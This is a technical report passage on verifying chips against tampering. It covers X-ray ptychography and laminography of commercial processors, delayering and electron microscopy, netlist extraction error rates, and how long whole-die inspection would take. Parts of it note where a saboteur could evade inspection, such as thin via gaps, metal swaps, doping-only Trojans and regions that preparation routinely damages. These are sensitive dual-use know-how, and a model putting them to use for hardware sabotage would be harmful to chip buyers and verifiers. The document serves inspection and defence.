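The first images to show a commercial processor's wiring in this way were of a 22 nm-node Intel Pentium G3260 that Levi and Aeppli's team had bought in a shop. The team removed the package, then cut a pillar 10 µm wide out of the die because ordinary tomography needs views from all sides and X-rays at this energy penetrate only about 30 µm. As the pillar turned, a beam 2 µm wide scanned it in overlapping spots. *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, the 2017 paper on the experiment, reports a resolution of 14.6 nm. According to Robinson (2017), in *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*, the narrowest wires in the published image were about 45 nm wide, and viewers could follow individual connections down to the transistors. A later scan of a pillar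 of the same width took about 23 hours, with 914 views at 90 seconds each.

The researchers did not have Intel's layout, so they could not check their image of its chip against the design. They did have the design of another chip they scanned, a 110 nm-node circuit developed at the Paul Scherrer Institute. The image of this second chip showed transistor gates with contacts of uneven thickness, some of which seemed not to be fully connected. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with the chip, so an inspector who expected it to look exactly like the design would have raised a false alarm.

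Two years later the team no longer needed a pillar. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019), in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, imaged a 2.5 by 2.5 mm logic chip from the 16 nm node. They polished the silicon on its back down to 20 µm and mounted the whole chip in a purpose-built laminography microscope. The beam met the chip at 61° from the perpendicular to its surface. At that angle the X-rays crossed about 41 µm of silicon, and roughly a quarter of them got through. Fewer than one in a billion would have passed through an unthinned die 0.7 mm thick, even head-on.

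The microscope can zoom from an overview to a more detailed scan of a smaller area. An overview of 300 by 300 µm at 500 nm resolution took 30 hours, and a scan of a circle 40 µm across at 18.9 nm resolution took 60 hours. The finer scan recorded 485 diffraction patterns at each of 2,872 views, or about 1.4 million in total. The finished image had 8.7 billion voxels and showed even the two lowest metal layers. A resolution of 18.9 nm means that the scan can distinguish lines 18.9 nm wide with gaps of the same width, or about 38 nm from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. That was fine enough for the 16 nm chip but would be marginal for the tightest wiring on newer ones.

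As in any laminography, resolution is worse in depth. Holler and colleagues partly made up for the missing edge-on views by constraining the material properties in the reconstruction and favoring images made of even areas with sharp borders, neither of which requires knowing the design. When they compared the result with tomography of the same region, cut out as a pillar, the vertical resolution was still worse than the horizontal. Horizontal wires are therefore easier to check than vias. A saboteur who disconnected a via by leaving a thin gap near its top would be more likely to escape notice than one who removed a wire of the same size.

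*Chip Scan* tested whether such images can reveal a discrepancy. The team replaced a small part of M1, a low metal layer, with a false pattern in the chip's layout file, then used software to compare the altered file with the X-ray image. The software marked the area correctly. It also detected false patterns of different densities and places where the metal was missing altogether. The chip itself was unaltered, but changing either the chip or the file would test the comparison. The size and kind of change matter more, because a replaced patch of wiring is much easier to spot than a cell that differs only in the position of a few vias. *Chip Scan* also gives no rate of false alarms.

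### Burst exposures and the 7 nm chip

After 2017 the Swiss group kept improving its equipment but could not get its resolution much below 15 nm. The first clue to the cause, a wobbling beam, was that the diffraction patterns became sharper with shorter exposures. Dong and colleagues describe the same problem at their own type of instrument, where the cooling system of the crystals that select the X-ray energy can vibrate several tens of times a second and move the beam by tens of nanometres. At 50 vibrations a second, an exposure of a tenth of a second averages over five full swings.

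Short exposures freeze the movement but catch too few photons. Burst ptychography solves this by recording many short frames at every spot. The software estimates where the beam was in each frame, groups frames with the same beam position, and adds up each group. Each sum then has enough photons and almost no blur. Other algorithms estimate the movement from a single long exposure, which is harder because the different beam positions are already mixed together. Bursts produce a lot of data and require a very fast detector. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) quotes Holler as expecting that burst ptychography could improve resolution at any existing ptychography beamline with enough computing power.

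To extend the depth of field, the group changed the tomography step. They replaced filtered backprojection, which assumes straight rays, with filtered back-propagation, which models how the computed wave spreads and refocuses as it is sent back through the volume. *Extended depth-of-field X-ray tomography at 4 nm resolution* (2024) reports that this increases the depth of field by a factor of ten or more, without the heavier calculation of following the wave from one thin slice of the chip to the next. A tenfold increase extends the depth of field from less than half a micrometre to about 4 µm, roughly the width of the sample the group used.

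That sample came from an AMD Ryzen processor made by TSMC at the 7 nm node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new x-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*. The group cut out a piece less than 5 µm wide with a focused ion beam and mounted it on a pin. They again used ordinary tomography, not laminography. Forty hours of data produced an image with 4 nm resolution, detailed enough to study individual transistors.

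The 2024 scan covered 14,000 resolution elements per second, where an element is a cube with sides equal to the resolution. That was 170 times the rate of the previous record at 7 nm. However, the 2024 scan imaged only about 3 µm³ of chip per hour, while the 2019 laminography scan imaged about 84 µm³. The 2019 scan covered only about 3,500 elements per second, but each was about 105 times as large. An inspector who needs only the pattern of wires and vias would do better with the older settings and the new corrections for blur.

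### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 conference paper by Aidukas and colleagues mainly covers the 4 nm image, burst exposures and the extended depth of field. They also write that X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection, and propose faster scans that exploit the regular structure lithography gives a chip. A chip consists of flat layers, and its lines run mainly in two directions, so some measurements add more information than others. The group announced ways of collecting data that use this to save time and reduce the dose, and ways of adjusting the settings for each viewing angle, but the paper gives no figures. An added wire might break the regular pattern, so an inspector would first want to know how well these methods show a wire that does.

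Software can also cut the number of views. Kang and colleagues replaced the usual reconstruction with a neural network trained only on the scan itself. They used 125 views instead of 2,000, which cut exposure time from 11.1 hours to about 42 minutes. The network filled the gap in the depth data more smoothly than the conventional method. However, the team had no independent picture of the chip and measured the network's errors against their own 2,000-view image. They left out the layers where that image was ambiguous, which is where an inspector would most need help. A related method, *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, uses the regular geometry of chips as prior knowledge. This brings back the risk that the reconstruction shows what a normal chip would contain instead of what the scanned chip contains.

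Gruen and colleagues reconstructed a chip's wiring from a flawed scan. At the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg, they scanned an STM32 microcontroller from the 40 nm node after exposing its die and thinning it from the back. They took 240 views across 120°, with 2,116 patterns per view. The recorded scan positions were slightly off, and the usual procedure, which reconstructs each view separately and then combines them, produced streaks and broken wires. The team instead fitted a single three-dimensional object to all the patterns at once. They built it from up to 160 million small blobs of adjustable size, shape and position, which needed a fifteenth of the memory of a voxel grid. The new image clearly shows repeated wiring in the lowest metal layer and the contact plugs below it. Edges are blurred over about 23 nm, though the team measured this only at selected places. The image covers about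 42 by 42 by 6 µm and took 35 hours to compute on one Nvidia H200 processor. The result is encouraging for tamper detection because fitting all the data together removed the streaks, which can look like missing or added metal, without any knowledge of the layout.

Newer synchrotrons produce far more coherent X-rays. Dong and colleagues worked at one of them, the High Energy Photon Source in Beijing, and reached a resolution of 7.8 nm in a two-dimensional image about 11 µm across. Each of their two scans took half an hour. They focused the beam with mirrors, which work the same way at all energies, whereas the lenses in the sharpest earlier experiments work only in a narrow range. The experimenters can therefore change the energy without realigning everything, which would help to tell chemical elements apart. The sample was a gold test pattern, not a chip, and its finest lines were 30 nm wide.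 They estimated the resolution from the agreement between the two scans and the sharpness of edges, not by distinguishing two features 8 nm apart.

The Swiss Light Source has completed its upgrade, which is expected to increase its coherent X-rays 40-fold. *Physics Today* estimates that this could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes the new beamline and a fast shutter built to withstand the stronger beam, but the chip result it cites is still the 4 nm image taken before the upgrade.

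Imaging chips at better than 1 nm appears to face at least two barriers, although Levi sees no real barrier after a few upgrades in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024). By the fourth-power rule, going from 4 nm to 1 nm takes 256 times as many photons, so scanning the same tiny pillar would take more than ten days even with a source 40 times brighter. The depth of field would also fall by another factor of 16, to about 30 nm before any correction. Inspectors do not need 1 nm resolution to look for altered wiring.

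### Which materials and structures show up

The phase shift depends mainly on the number of electrons per unit volume in a material. Copper has about 3.5 times as many as silicon, and tungsten nearly seven times as many, so wires and contacts stand out. Aluminium has only about 12% more than silicon. Silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, has about 5% fewer than silicon, so the silicon parts of a transistor look faint compared with the metal around them. *Chip Scan* lists copper, aluminium, tungsten and silicides (compounds of silicon with a metal) as materials that such images can identify in a 16 nm chip.

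Two metals with similar electron densities are harder to tell apart. Cobalt, which some manufacturers are exploring as a replacement for copper in the narrowest wires, has an electron density within a few per cent of copper's. If a saboteur swapped one for the other to make a wire wear out early, the wire would have the same shape and almost the same brightness in the image. Images taken at several X-ray energies could distinguish the metals, because each starts to absorb strongly at a different energy.

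Doping hardly shows in the images. Even in heavily doped silicon, only about one atom in 500 is a dopant, which changes the electron density by a few tenths of a per cent at most. The same microscope could in principle detect dopants by X-ray fluorescence, the radiation that atoms give off at energies specific to each element. *Chip Scan* suggests using this to identify types of transistor but reports no such measurement, so for now a Trojan that consists only of altered doping would go undetected.

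X-ray images also do not show individual atoms. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* describes electron ptychography of the newest transistors, in which the gate surrounds a channel only 5 nm thick. The technique resolved the roughness of the channel's surface and the strain in the silicon. Manufacturers need this detail to improve a process. A Trojan made of added or replaced cells also changes contacts and usually wiring, which X-rays can image.

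### Does the chip survive?

The developers of these methods call them non-destructive, and the X-rays leave the imaged wiring in place. None of the chip experiments meets the stricter definition, which requires an intact package, an intact die and a chip that still works. The Intel and AMD samples were tiny pieces cut from processors. The 16 nm chip and the microcontroller kept their circuit layers but lost most of the silicon behind them. Aidukas and colleagues list the ability to image fully intact dies as an advantage of X-rays, but the 4 nm image in their paper comes from the AMD pillar.

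The chip might need less thinning at higher X-ray energies. At 12.4 keV, about 5% of the photons would get through 0.7 mm of silicon with the beam perpendicular to the chip, and about 0.2% at the 61° slant. A thin copper wire also shifts the wave only half as much as at 6.2 keV. A source a hundred times brighter might make up for both effects. The package, or at least any part of it that blocks the beam, would still have to come off.

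Thinning alone need not stop a chip from working, since the transistors occupy only the top of the silicon, and memory makers routinely stack dies a few tens of micrometres thick. But the published accounts of these experiments report no electrical test after a scan. Aidukas and colleagues still describe imaging a chip in operation as a future possibility. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos, in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging*, expect laminography to make this much simpler because it doesn't require cutting out a pillar first.

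Radiation is probably the greater obstacle. Dong and colleagues recorded about 370 million photons in each of the 961 patterns of a scan. If those photons had spread evenly over the whole image, silicon in place of the test pattern would have absorbed roughly 10 million Gy. By the fourth-power rule, a scan at 19 nm would need perhaps a thirty-fifth of that dose, which is still hundreds of thousands of gray. A few hundred can be enough to damage a microprocessor. Transistors at recent nodes have thinner insulators and may tolerate much more, and the beam hits only the region under inspection. Even so, *Chip Scan* mentions that high doses can slightly deform the sample, which the software has to correct for. Until someone tests whether a working chip still runs after a scan, an inspector should expect to lose every chip examined this way.

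The wiring is still there after the scan, so a second team can image the same piece again at another resolution or with another instrument. If two parties disagree about what an image shows, they can both re-examine the piece of chip it came from.

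## Opening, delayering and electron microscopy

An electron microscope resolves details of a few nanometres and fits in an ordinary laboratory, but at the usual settings its beam reaches less than a micrometre into a chip. To see every layer, a team has to open the package, then image each layer and strip it off to expose the next. This process destroys the chip and leaves only the images.

The techniques come from reverse engineering, the reconstruction of a circuit from the finished chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on the subject and describes five stages for chips: preparing the sample, imaging it, joining the images, identifying the structures in them, and extracting a netlist.

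### Opening the package

Most packages are plastic, which analysts usually remove with hot acid. For *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), researchers drilled off a processor's heat sink and exposed the die with fuming nitric acid. The die normally survives because, according to *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), a seal layer protects the circuit at the front and the back usually has more silicon than the chip needs. But nitric acid dissolves copper and silver, so it can eat away the bond wires, which would be the main clue to an added die. The X-ray scan therefore has to come before the acid.

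An oxygen plasma burns the plastic away more slowly and spares most wires, but it leaves the silica grains that manufacturers mix into the plastic. A laser is faster but would damage the die, so the operator stops before reaching the die and finishes with acid or plasma. Milling works on metal lids, including those that cover several dies in advanced packages, but it leaves grit and scratches, and a tool that goes too deep cracks the die. In an AI chip, the team must then detach the processor from its interposer and take apart the memory stacks, because each die in a stack needs its own inspection.

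### Removing layers from the front

Delayering from the front starts with the broad wires at the top and ends at the transistors. The operator needs to know the thickness of each layer beforehand, so usually sacrifices one chip by sawing through it and polishing the cut face. According to *CRESS* (2026), this cross-section shows the technology node and the materials and dimensions of the layers. The operator then chooses how to remove the material, often combining several methods.

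| Method | How it removes material | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | An abrasive grinds the surface, often with the help of chemicals | Scratches, smeared metal, edges that wear faster than the middle |
| Wet etching | A liquid dissolves one material and spares others | Hollows beneath wires, because the liquid also works sideways |
| Plasma etching | Reactive gas and ions eat mostly straight down | Residue on the surface |
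| Ion beam | Fast ions knock atoms out of the surface | Steps between materials that erode at different speeds |

All these methods have to keep the surface parallel to the layers. The lowest layers of a recent chip are roughly 0.1 µm thick. On a die 25 mm wide, a tilt of four millionths of a radian puts one edge a whole layer deeper than the other, so one image shows parts of both layers. Botero, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, also warn that freshly exposed metal oxidizes in air, which makes its brightness uneven.

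The operator also has to stop removing material at the right moment. They can pause to check the surface under a microscope, or monitor the ultraviolet light that atoms emit when an ion beam hits them. Each element emits at its own wavelengths, so a rise in copper's signal means the beam has reached the next wiring layer.

The researchers who opened the x86 processor wanted only one memory array, which they found at the seventh layer, so they kept that region flat and let the rest of the die become uneven. They estimated that the whole processor would have needed a more controlled process and several months of work. An inspector looking for tampering can't limit the work to one region, because the alteration could be anywhere.

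### Thinning from the back

Delayering a chip from the back reaches the standard cells first, whereas delayering from the front reaches them last, after errors from every earlier step have accumulated. If a processor is mounted face down, opening the package exposes its back.

The silicon on this side is hundreds of micrometres thick. *EVHA* (2022) describes removing it quickly by milling, which leaves scratches, and then polishing slowly to restore a smooth surface. Puschner and colleagues milled their chips and then etched them with choline hydroxide, which dissolves silicon much faster than silicon dioxide. In their images, vias are bright spots, the silicon dioxide between transistors is grey, and the remaining silicon is dark. The images show most cells clearly but not the wires that connect them. The etch can also remove the doped silicon. If the operator stops earlier, some doped regions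 are visible in an electron microscope because they take on a different voltage under the beam.

Botero and colleagues report that mechanical stress can warp a die once thinning has removed most of its silicon, and that a warped die delayers unevenly. The thickness of the remaining silicon also varies. Machines can thin it to between 0.5 and 1.5 µm, and *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) proposes measuring the remaining thickness with the electron microscope. Electrons penetrate deeper at higher voltage, so the voltage at which buried structures become visible indicates how much silicon still covers them.

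In the most advanced published example, *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (2025), DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues eroded the chips with argon ions while water vapour settled on the surface. The water slows the erosion of copper and silicon dioxide by different amounts, so both erode at about the same rate. The images show individual vias and wires in the lowest metal layers. However, capacitors on the chip collected charge from the beam and eroded more slowly than their surroundings. Remnants of transistor gates were still there when the neighbouring areas were clean. The team plans to neutralize the charge with a flood of electrons.

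### How the microscope forms an image

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) moves a focused beam of electrons across the surface point by point. Wilson, Lu and colleagues explain in *REFICS* that the brightness of each pixel depends on how many electrons reach the detector from that point. Some are backscattered electrons, which come from the beam and bounce off atomic nuclei. Heavy atoms reflect more of them, so copper looks bright and silicon dioxide looks dark. This contrast is why operators prefer backscattered electrons for imaging metal layers. The beam also knocks secondary electrons out of the top few nanometres of the sample. More of these escape at edges, so they show fine surface relief such as transistor gates.

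A higher beam voltage reveals deeper layers. In an example from Botero and colleagues, a 5 kV beam showed only the doped layer at the surface, while a 15 kV beam also showed contacts and metal beneath it. Operators usually stay at or below 5 kV so that one layer does not show through another. Holding the beam longer on each pixel reduces noise but takes more time and builds up a film of contamination. Insulating areas can charge up and appear unusually bright or dark, and a thin coat of carbon or platinum helps prevent this. Vibration and drift distort straight lines.

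Some irregularities were in the chip before anyone opened it. If a chip has been in use, strong currents may have moved metal atoms along a wire and changed the wire's shape. An inspector who takes chips from a working data centre should expect such wires and not mistake them for sabotage.

### Joining the images

*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) gives 10,000 by 10,000 pixels or more as a typical SEM image size. At 5 nm per pixel, a 10,000 by 10,000 pixel image covers 50 by 50 µm. If neighbouring images overlap by 5 µm, a die the size of the one in AMD's Fiji processor needs about 307,000 images per layer, or 31 terabytes at one byte per pixel.

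Software stitches the images together by shifting the overlapping strips until they match best. In memory blocks and other repetitive areas, the strips match almost equally well at several positions. If the software places them off by a single wire spacing, every wire at the seam appears to continue into the one next to it. As a remedy, Botero and colleagues mention using blemishes left by delayering as landmarks, since no two look the same.

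Small errors also add up when images are stitched. In a row of 600 images, a random error of one pixel at each seam grows to about √600, or 24 pixels, which is 0.12 µm. If every seam is off by one pixel in the same direction, the total is 3 µm, and the end of the row is several cells out of place. Better software therefore adjusts many neighbouring images together. Even so, Puschner and colleagues found that their stitched images were slightly trapezoidal and had to correct the perspective to fit them to the layout.

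The software then stacks the layers, using points that appear in two adjacent layers to warp one image onto the other. The warp should change only gradually across the die, because a warp that bent sharply around a single wire might cancel out a displacement a saboteur had made.

Dirt and uneven removal also affect the data. Debris or dust caused false alarms at 161 of the 3.4 million cells that Puschner and colleagues checked on four chips. A grain could also hide an added via. Leftover material changes brightness and distorts shapes, while removing too much material destroys part of the layer. Wilson and colleagues note that in some projects, correcting errors took longer than acquiring the images. They recommend identifying bad images during the microscope session, when the team can still clean the surface and try again.

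### From images to a netlist

Circuit extraction begins with segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a wire, a via, another structure or the background. Reverse engineers used to do this by hand on large prints, but software now does most of it. A brightness threshold finds many metal wires, but neural networks handle complex structures better, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026).

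The software next follows connections from layer to layer. If separate vias join wires A and B in the first metal layer to wire C in the second, the three wires form a single electrical connection. If preparation has torn out the via between B and C, the extracted circuit has two separate connections, and B may have no source of signal.

The software identifies the cells by comparing the cell layer with a library of reference pictures, one for each type. If no library exists, it can build one from patterns that repeat across the chip. It can also find the individual transistors and work out from their wiring which logic gate they form. Identifying the cells completes the netlist. An inspector who has the agreed layout can compare the images with it directly, without a netlist. The netlist is useful when the reference is itself a netlist, or when someone wants to know what an unexpected circuit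 does.

Gehrmann and colleagues published some of the best current error rates. They took Meta's image segmentation model, which had been trained on everyday pictures, and trained it further on SEM images of metal layers from seven chips. They counted electrical errors, which included broken wires, wires wrongly joined, wires detected where none existed and wires missed. On other images of the same seven chips, the model made 263 errors across 36,413 metal lines, or 0.72%. U-Net, an older type of network, classified nearly as many pixels correctly (96.6% against 97.2%) but made 1,618 electrical errors. Pixel accuracy is a poor guide to electrical errors because a gap of a few pixels can break a wire while barely changing the percentage of pixels classified correctly.

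On seven chips that the model had not seen in training, the error rate was 5.53%, compared with 22.25% for the best earlier method. A final version, trained on all 14 chips, had an error rate of 0.62% on new images of those chips. An inspector examining a type of chip for the first time should expect an error rate closer to 5.53%. Labelling some of that chip's images by hand and training the model on them should bring the rate in later inspections closer to 0.62%.

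Even the lower rate means a lot of work on a large processor. On a chip with a billion metal lines, 0.62% would be 6.2 million errors, which would take one person about 50 working years to check at one minute each. Software can find some errors automatically by looking for faults that a working circuit should not have, such as a gate input without a source or two ordinary gate outputs wired together. Karadağ and colleagues nevertheless consider fully automated recognition unrealistic.

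Networks can also fail badly on unfamiliar images. Wilson and colleagues tested several on simulated SEM images and scored how closely the area each network marked overlapped the correct area, with 1 as a perfect match. One network scored 0.93 on the layer that forms the transistor gates after training on that layer, but only 0.06 after training on metal wires. Gehrmann and colleagues found that a version of their model that processed only small patches sometimes drew wires where the image showed none. Their final system combines it with a version that processes the whole image, and refers a patch to a person if both results look unreliable. An inspector should keep the raw images because nobody can take them again.

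These error rates come from older chips than an AI agreement would cover. The 14 chips have structure sizes from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. For legal reasons, the team could not publish its images of 13 of them. Among the 40 publications on chip reverse engineering that Karadağ and colleagues could sort by node, most dealt with 180 to 28 nm, and only four with 22 nm or below. The 10 nm work by DiBattista and colleagues, which drew on a project funded by a US intelligence research agency, suggests that governments can do more than the academic literature shows. But DiBattista and colleagues found that uneven brightness across the wires made conventional extraction difficult or impossible, and that early attempts with AI were more promising.

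### Electron microscopy compared with X-rays

| | Delayering and SEM | X-ray ptychography |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | A few nanometres within a layer | 4 nm in a tiny pillar, 18.9 nm in a thinned die |
| Layers | One at a time | All in one scan, but less sharp in depth with laminography |
| Contrast | Metal, insulator and gates, and some doping with special methods | Strong for metal, faint for silicon and insulator, almost none for doping |
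| Area | A whole die, image by image | Tens to hundreds of micrometres across in published scans |
| Equipment | SEM and tools for polishing, etching or ion milling | Synchrotron |
| What is left | Images | Images and the scanned piece |

The equipment required limits who can repeat an inspection. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods so far either need a synchrotron or, like the laboratory instrument at NIST, offer limited resolution. SEMs are much more common, and Botero and colleagues put the rental cost at around 100 euros an hour. A full set of preparation and imaging tools costs millions of dollars, according to Karadağ and colleagues, but most states can afford that.

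A Verifier could therefore inspect chips at home with its own staff, and so could a neutral state. Each would need a different chip, however, because inspection destroys the chip. Fewer states could repeat a synchrotron scan, but they could scan the same chip, so X-rays are better for settling a dispute over a single wire.

### When a layer is ruined

If an operator polishes too far and destroys part of the second metal layer before anyone has imaged it, that area counts as uninspected, and the team cannot report that the whole chip matches. The images already taken are still valid, and the layers underneath may be intact. One confirmed alteration elsewhere is still enough to reject the chip.

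Preparation sometimes removes metal lines but leaves their outlines, as images from Gehrmann and colleagues show. An outline is evidence that the factory made the line, since a line that was never made would not leave one.

If no trace of the missing wires remains, the vias above and below the gap show where the wires began and ended, but not which ends were connected. Suppose three vias enter the damaged area from above and three leave it below, and each missing wire joined one upper via to one lower via. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements. With ten vias on each side there are 3,628,800, and an attacker may need to swap only two connections. The agreed layout shows the intended arrangement, but it can't be used to fill the gap, because the inspection has to establish whether the chip matches that layout.

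The missing images can only come from a second chip. Botero and colleagues report that the reverse-engineering company Chipworks, now TechInsights, recommended having at least one die for every layer. If each chip loses 2% of a layer at independent random places, 0.04% of the layer will be missing from both of two chips. On a die of Fiji's size that is 0.25 mm², enough for about 380,000 cells at the density of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined. A third chip would reduce the missing area to about 0.005 mm², or about 7,500 cells.

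However, damage can recur in the same places from chip to chip. The capacitors that delayered slowly for DiBattista and colleagues are in the same places on every chip of that model, and polishing tends to wear down the edges of every die. An attacker who knows this could put the alteration where imaging usually fails. The team should therefore prepare the second chip differently, for example from the front if it opened the first from the back.

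An altered mask changes every chip made with it, so if part of one chip is damaged, images of the same area on a second chip can complete the inspection. But if someone altered or swapped a single chip after manufacture, a clean second chip is no evidence about the damaged area of the first.

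## How long it takes to image a whole chip

The sharpest X-ray scans of chips cover areas a few micrometres to a few tens of micrometres across. The die of AMD's Fiji processor is 27 mm long, and an attacker can alter any part of it. Whether an inspector can check all of it depends on throughput, the area or volume that an instrument images per hour at a stated resolution.

Comparing imaging speeds requires taking resolution into account. The laboratory instrument of Fonseca and colleagues imaged about 1,200 µm³ in ten hours, or 120 µm³ per hour, while the Swiss laminography scan of a 16 nm chip in 2019 covered only 84 µm³ per hour. But the Swiss scan resolved 18.9 nm and the laboratory scan 77 nm, so one resolution element (a cube as wide as the resolution) in the laboratory scan had the volume of 68 in the Swiss scan. The laboratory instrument imaged about 70 resolution elements per second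 and the Swiss one about 3,500. *Coherent imaging at the diffraction limit* (2014) gives a rate of around 3,000 per second for a scan of coated porous glass at 22 nm. The record scan of 2024 reached 14,000 per second at 4 nm. From 2014 to 2024, the rate rose less than fivefold, while the volume of each element shrank by a factor of about 170.

### Why finer detail takes so much longer

To see details half as large over the same area, an inspector needs four times as many pixels in each X-ray view and about twice as many views, and the resulting 3D image has eight times as many voxels. Smaller details also disturb the beam less, so it takes more photons to detect them above the noise. Under the fourth-power rule for ptychography, the scan needs 16 times as many photons in total, so it takes 16 times as long with the same source. Going from 18.9 nm to 4 nm resolution multiplies the time by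 about 500.

The time an electron microscope takes grows with the number of pixels. At 5 nm per pixel, a square centimetre has 4 trillion pixels, and a beam that spends one microsecond on each takes 46 days to scan them all. At 2.5 nm per pixel, it takes 185 days.

These rules cover only the time spent collecting photons or electrons. The instrument also needs time to move, settle and read out its detector. Per unit of area, the Swiss team's 2019 overview scan at 500 nm was 143 times as fast as its detailed scan at 18.9 nm. The fourth-power rule predicts a factor of about 490,000, so something other than photon collection must have limited the overview's speed, probably the time the microscope needed at each position. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, reduced this overhead by scanning continuously instead of stopping at every spot. They recorded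 up to 9,000 diffraction patterns per second, compared with an average of about six in the detailed Swiss scan.

### One square centimetre at published rates

The last column of this table is an extrapolation, not a result from any of the teams. It scales each published rate up to 1 cm², about the size of Apple's M1 processor, and assumes that the instrument runs day and night.

| Scan | Detail | Published rate | Time for 1 cm² |
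|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss laminography, 2019, overview | 500 nm | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | 3.8 years |
| Swiss laminography, 2019, close-up | 18.9 nm | 1,257 µm² in 60 hours | 545 years |
| Swiss burst ptychography, 2024 | 4 nm | 14,000 elements per second | 35,000 years for a layer 10 µm thick |
| Ptychographic tomography at Argonne, 2022 | 14 nm voxels | 2,339 µm² in 12.5 hours | 61 years |
| NIST laboratory instrument, 2026 | 77 nm | 1,200 µm³ in 10 hours | 320 years for a layer 3.3 µm thick |
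| SEM, cell layer of a 28 nm chip | Vias visible | 0.962 mm² in 36 hours | 156 days |

The Argonne scan comes from *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT)*. It was about nine times as fast as the Swiss close-up, mainly because the instrument recorded 500 patterns per second without stopping. Its resolution is probably coarser than its voxel size suggests, because a neural network trained on similar chip images doubled the number of pixels along each side before the final reconstruction, and a network can't add detail that the scan did not measure. The NIST figure would fall to about 60 years if two hours of data are enough, as Fonseca and colleagues found.

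Electron microscopy is much faster, but the 156 days cover only one layer. That estimate uses a rate from Puschner and colleagues, whose imaging times for four chips show that the technology node is a poor predictor of imaging time. Their 40 nm chip took 53 hours for 1.052 mm², longer than the 28 nm chip took for nearly the same area. They suggest that less noisy images would improve detection on the 28 nm chip, but reducing noise with the same microscope usually takes more time per pixel. A reliable inspection may therefore take longer than 156 days.

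A processor with 15 metal layers and one layer of cells would take 6.8 years on one microscope if every layer took as long to image as the cells. On the same assumption, a die the size of Fiji's would take about 42 years. The broad wires near the top would take less time because they need less detail, but the cells in current AI chips would take more because they are smaller than those in a 28 nm chip. Preparing the layers would add to these totals.

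### What brighter synchrotrons could change

In *Chip Scan*, Holler and colleagues expected the supply of coherent X-rays to grow 10,000-fold. A new design of storage ring, pioneered at the MAX IV laboratory in Sweden, would contribute a factor of 100. Mirrors that let through a wider band of X-ray energies would contribute a factor of ten, and focusing with mirrors instead of patterned lenses would contribute another factor of ten. With all three improvements, they forecast that scanning 1 mm² at a resolution of 50 nm would take under 30 hours. At that speed, a square centimetre would take up to 125 days. Levi and Aeppli later forecast that surveying a square centimetre would take under 30 hours, but at a coarser resolution of 250 nm.

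If imaging time grows with the number of voxels and then falls by a factor of 10,000, scaling from the 500 nm overview gives 33 hours for 1 mm² at 50 nm and 27 hours for 1 cm² at 250 nm, close to both forecasts. Applying the full gain to the 18.9 nm scan is more useful to an inspector, because that scan showed the lowest wiring layers. The detector would then have to record patterns fast enough to match that gain, since the scan consisted of 1.4 million patterns and covering 1 cm² in the same way would take about 110 billion.

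| Gain in usable X-rays since 2019 | Time for 1 cm² at 18.9 nm | Patterns per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 545 years | 6 |
| 40-fold | 14 years | 260 |
| 1,000-fold | 200 days | 6,400 |
| 10,000-fold | 20 days | 64,000 |

Existing detectors could handle the 1,000-fold gain. *The Velociprobe* describes a two-dimensional chip scan at 10 nm resolution with 3,000 exposures per second, and Batey and colleagues tripled that rate. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported the fastest rate in *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources*, using a prototype detector that ran continuously at 20,000 frames per second. At that rate, recording 110 billion patterns takes 64 days, however bright the source is. A wider beam would need fewer patterns, but each pattern would need more pixels. Deng and colleagues also warn that the extra X-rays will speed up imaging only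 if instruments and algorithms also improve.

By late 2026 the gains were only partly in place. The Advanced Photon Source at Argonne completed an $815 million upgrade and is now the brightest synchrotron in the world, according to Photonics Online's *Argonne Celebrates Successful Completion Of The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade* (2026). Lang (2026), in *Upgraded APS Update*, quotes a colleague as saying that imaging tasks that took hours now take minutes. If that means a 60-fold speedup and it applies to chip imaging, a square centimetre at 18.9 nm would still take nine years.

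Argonne's new PtychoProbe instrument was due to open to users in mid-2026. *The PtychoProbe Beamline* gives its range as 10 by 10 mm for flat maps but only 3 mm for three-dimensional imaging. A flat map shows all the wiring layers on top of one another, so it could reveal a large patch of extra metal but not which layer the metal is in.

The Swiss upgrade is further behind. Menzel (2018), in *cSAXS at SLS2*, planned for gains of about 32-fold from the new ring, 3-fold from a new magnet array that generates the X-rays, and 10-fold from a wider energy band. These multiply to about 1,000, a tenth of the gain promised in *Chip Scan*. In 2026 the Paul Scherrer Institute reported that it had postponed installing the mirrors and was still commissioning the beamline. It listed the coherent flux, the number of usable X-rays per second, as yet to be determined, so the 1,000-fold gain is unconfirmed.

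Reconstruction methods that need fewer views could also help. The 16-fold saving that Kang and colleagues achieved would reduce 545 years to 34, if it also holds for the layers they left out of their test.

### Running many microscopes at once

Electron microscopes are common enough that an inspector can simply use more of them. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways of dividing the work. All of them need more equipment or more sophisticated equipment, and the first two also destroy more chips:

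- Different microscopes image different layers, each on its own copy of the chip.
- Several microscopes image the same layer on different copies, which the inspector needs anyway to remove noise.
- Many electron beams scan one layer together, or several microscopes each take a slice of the same chip.
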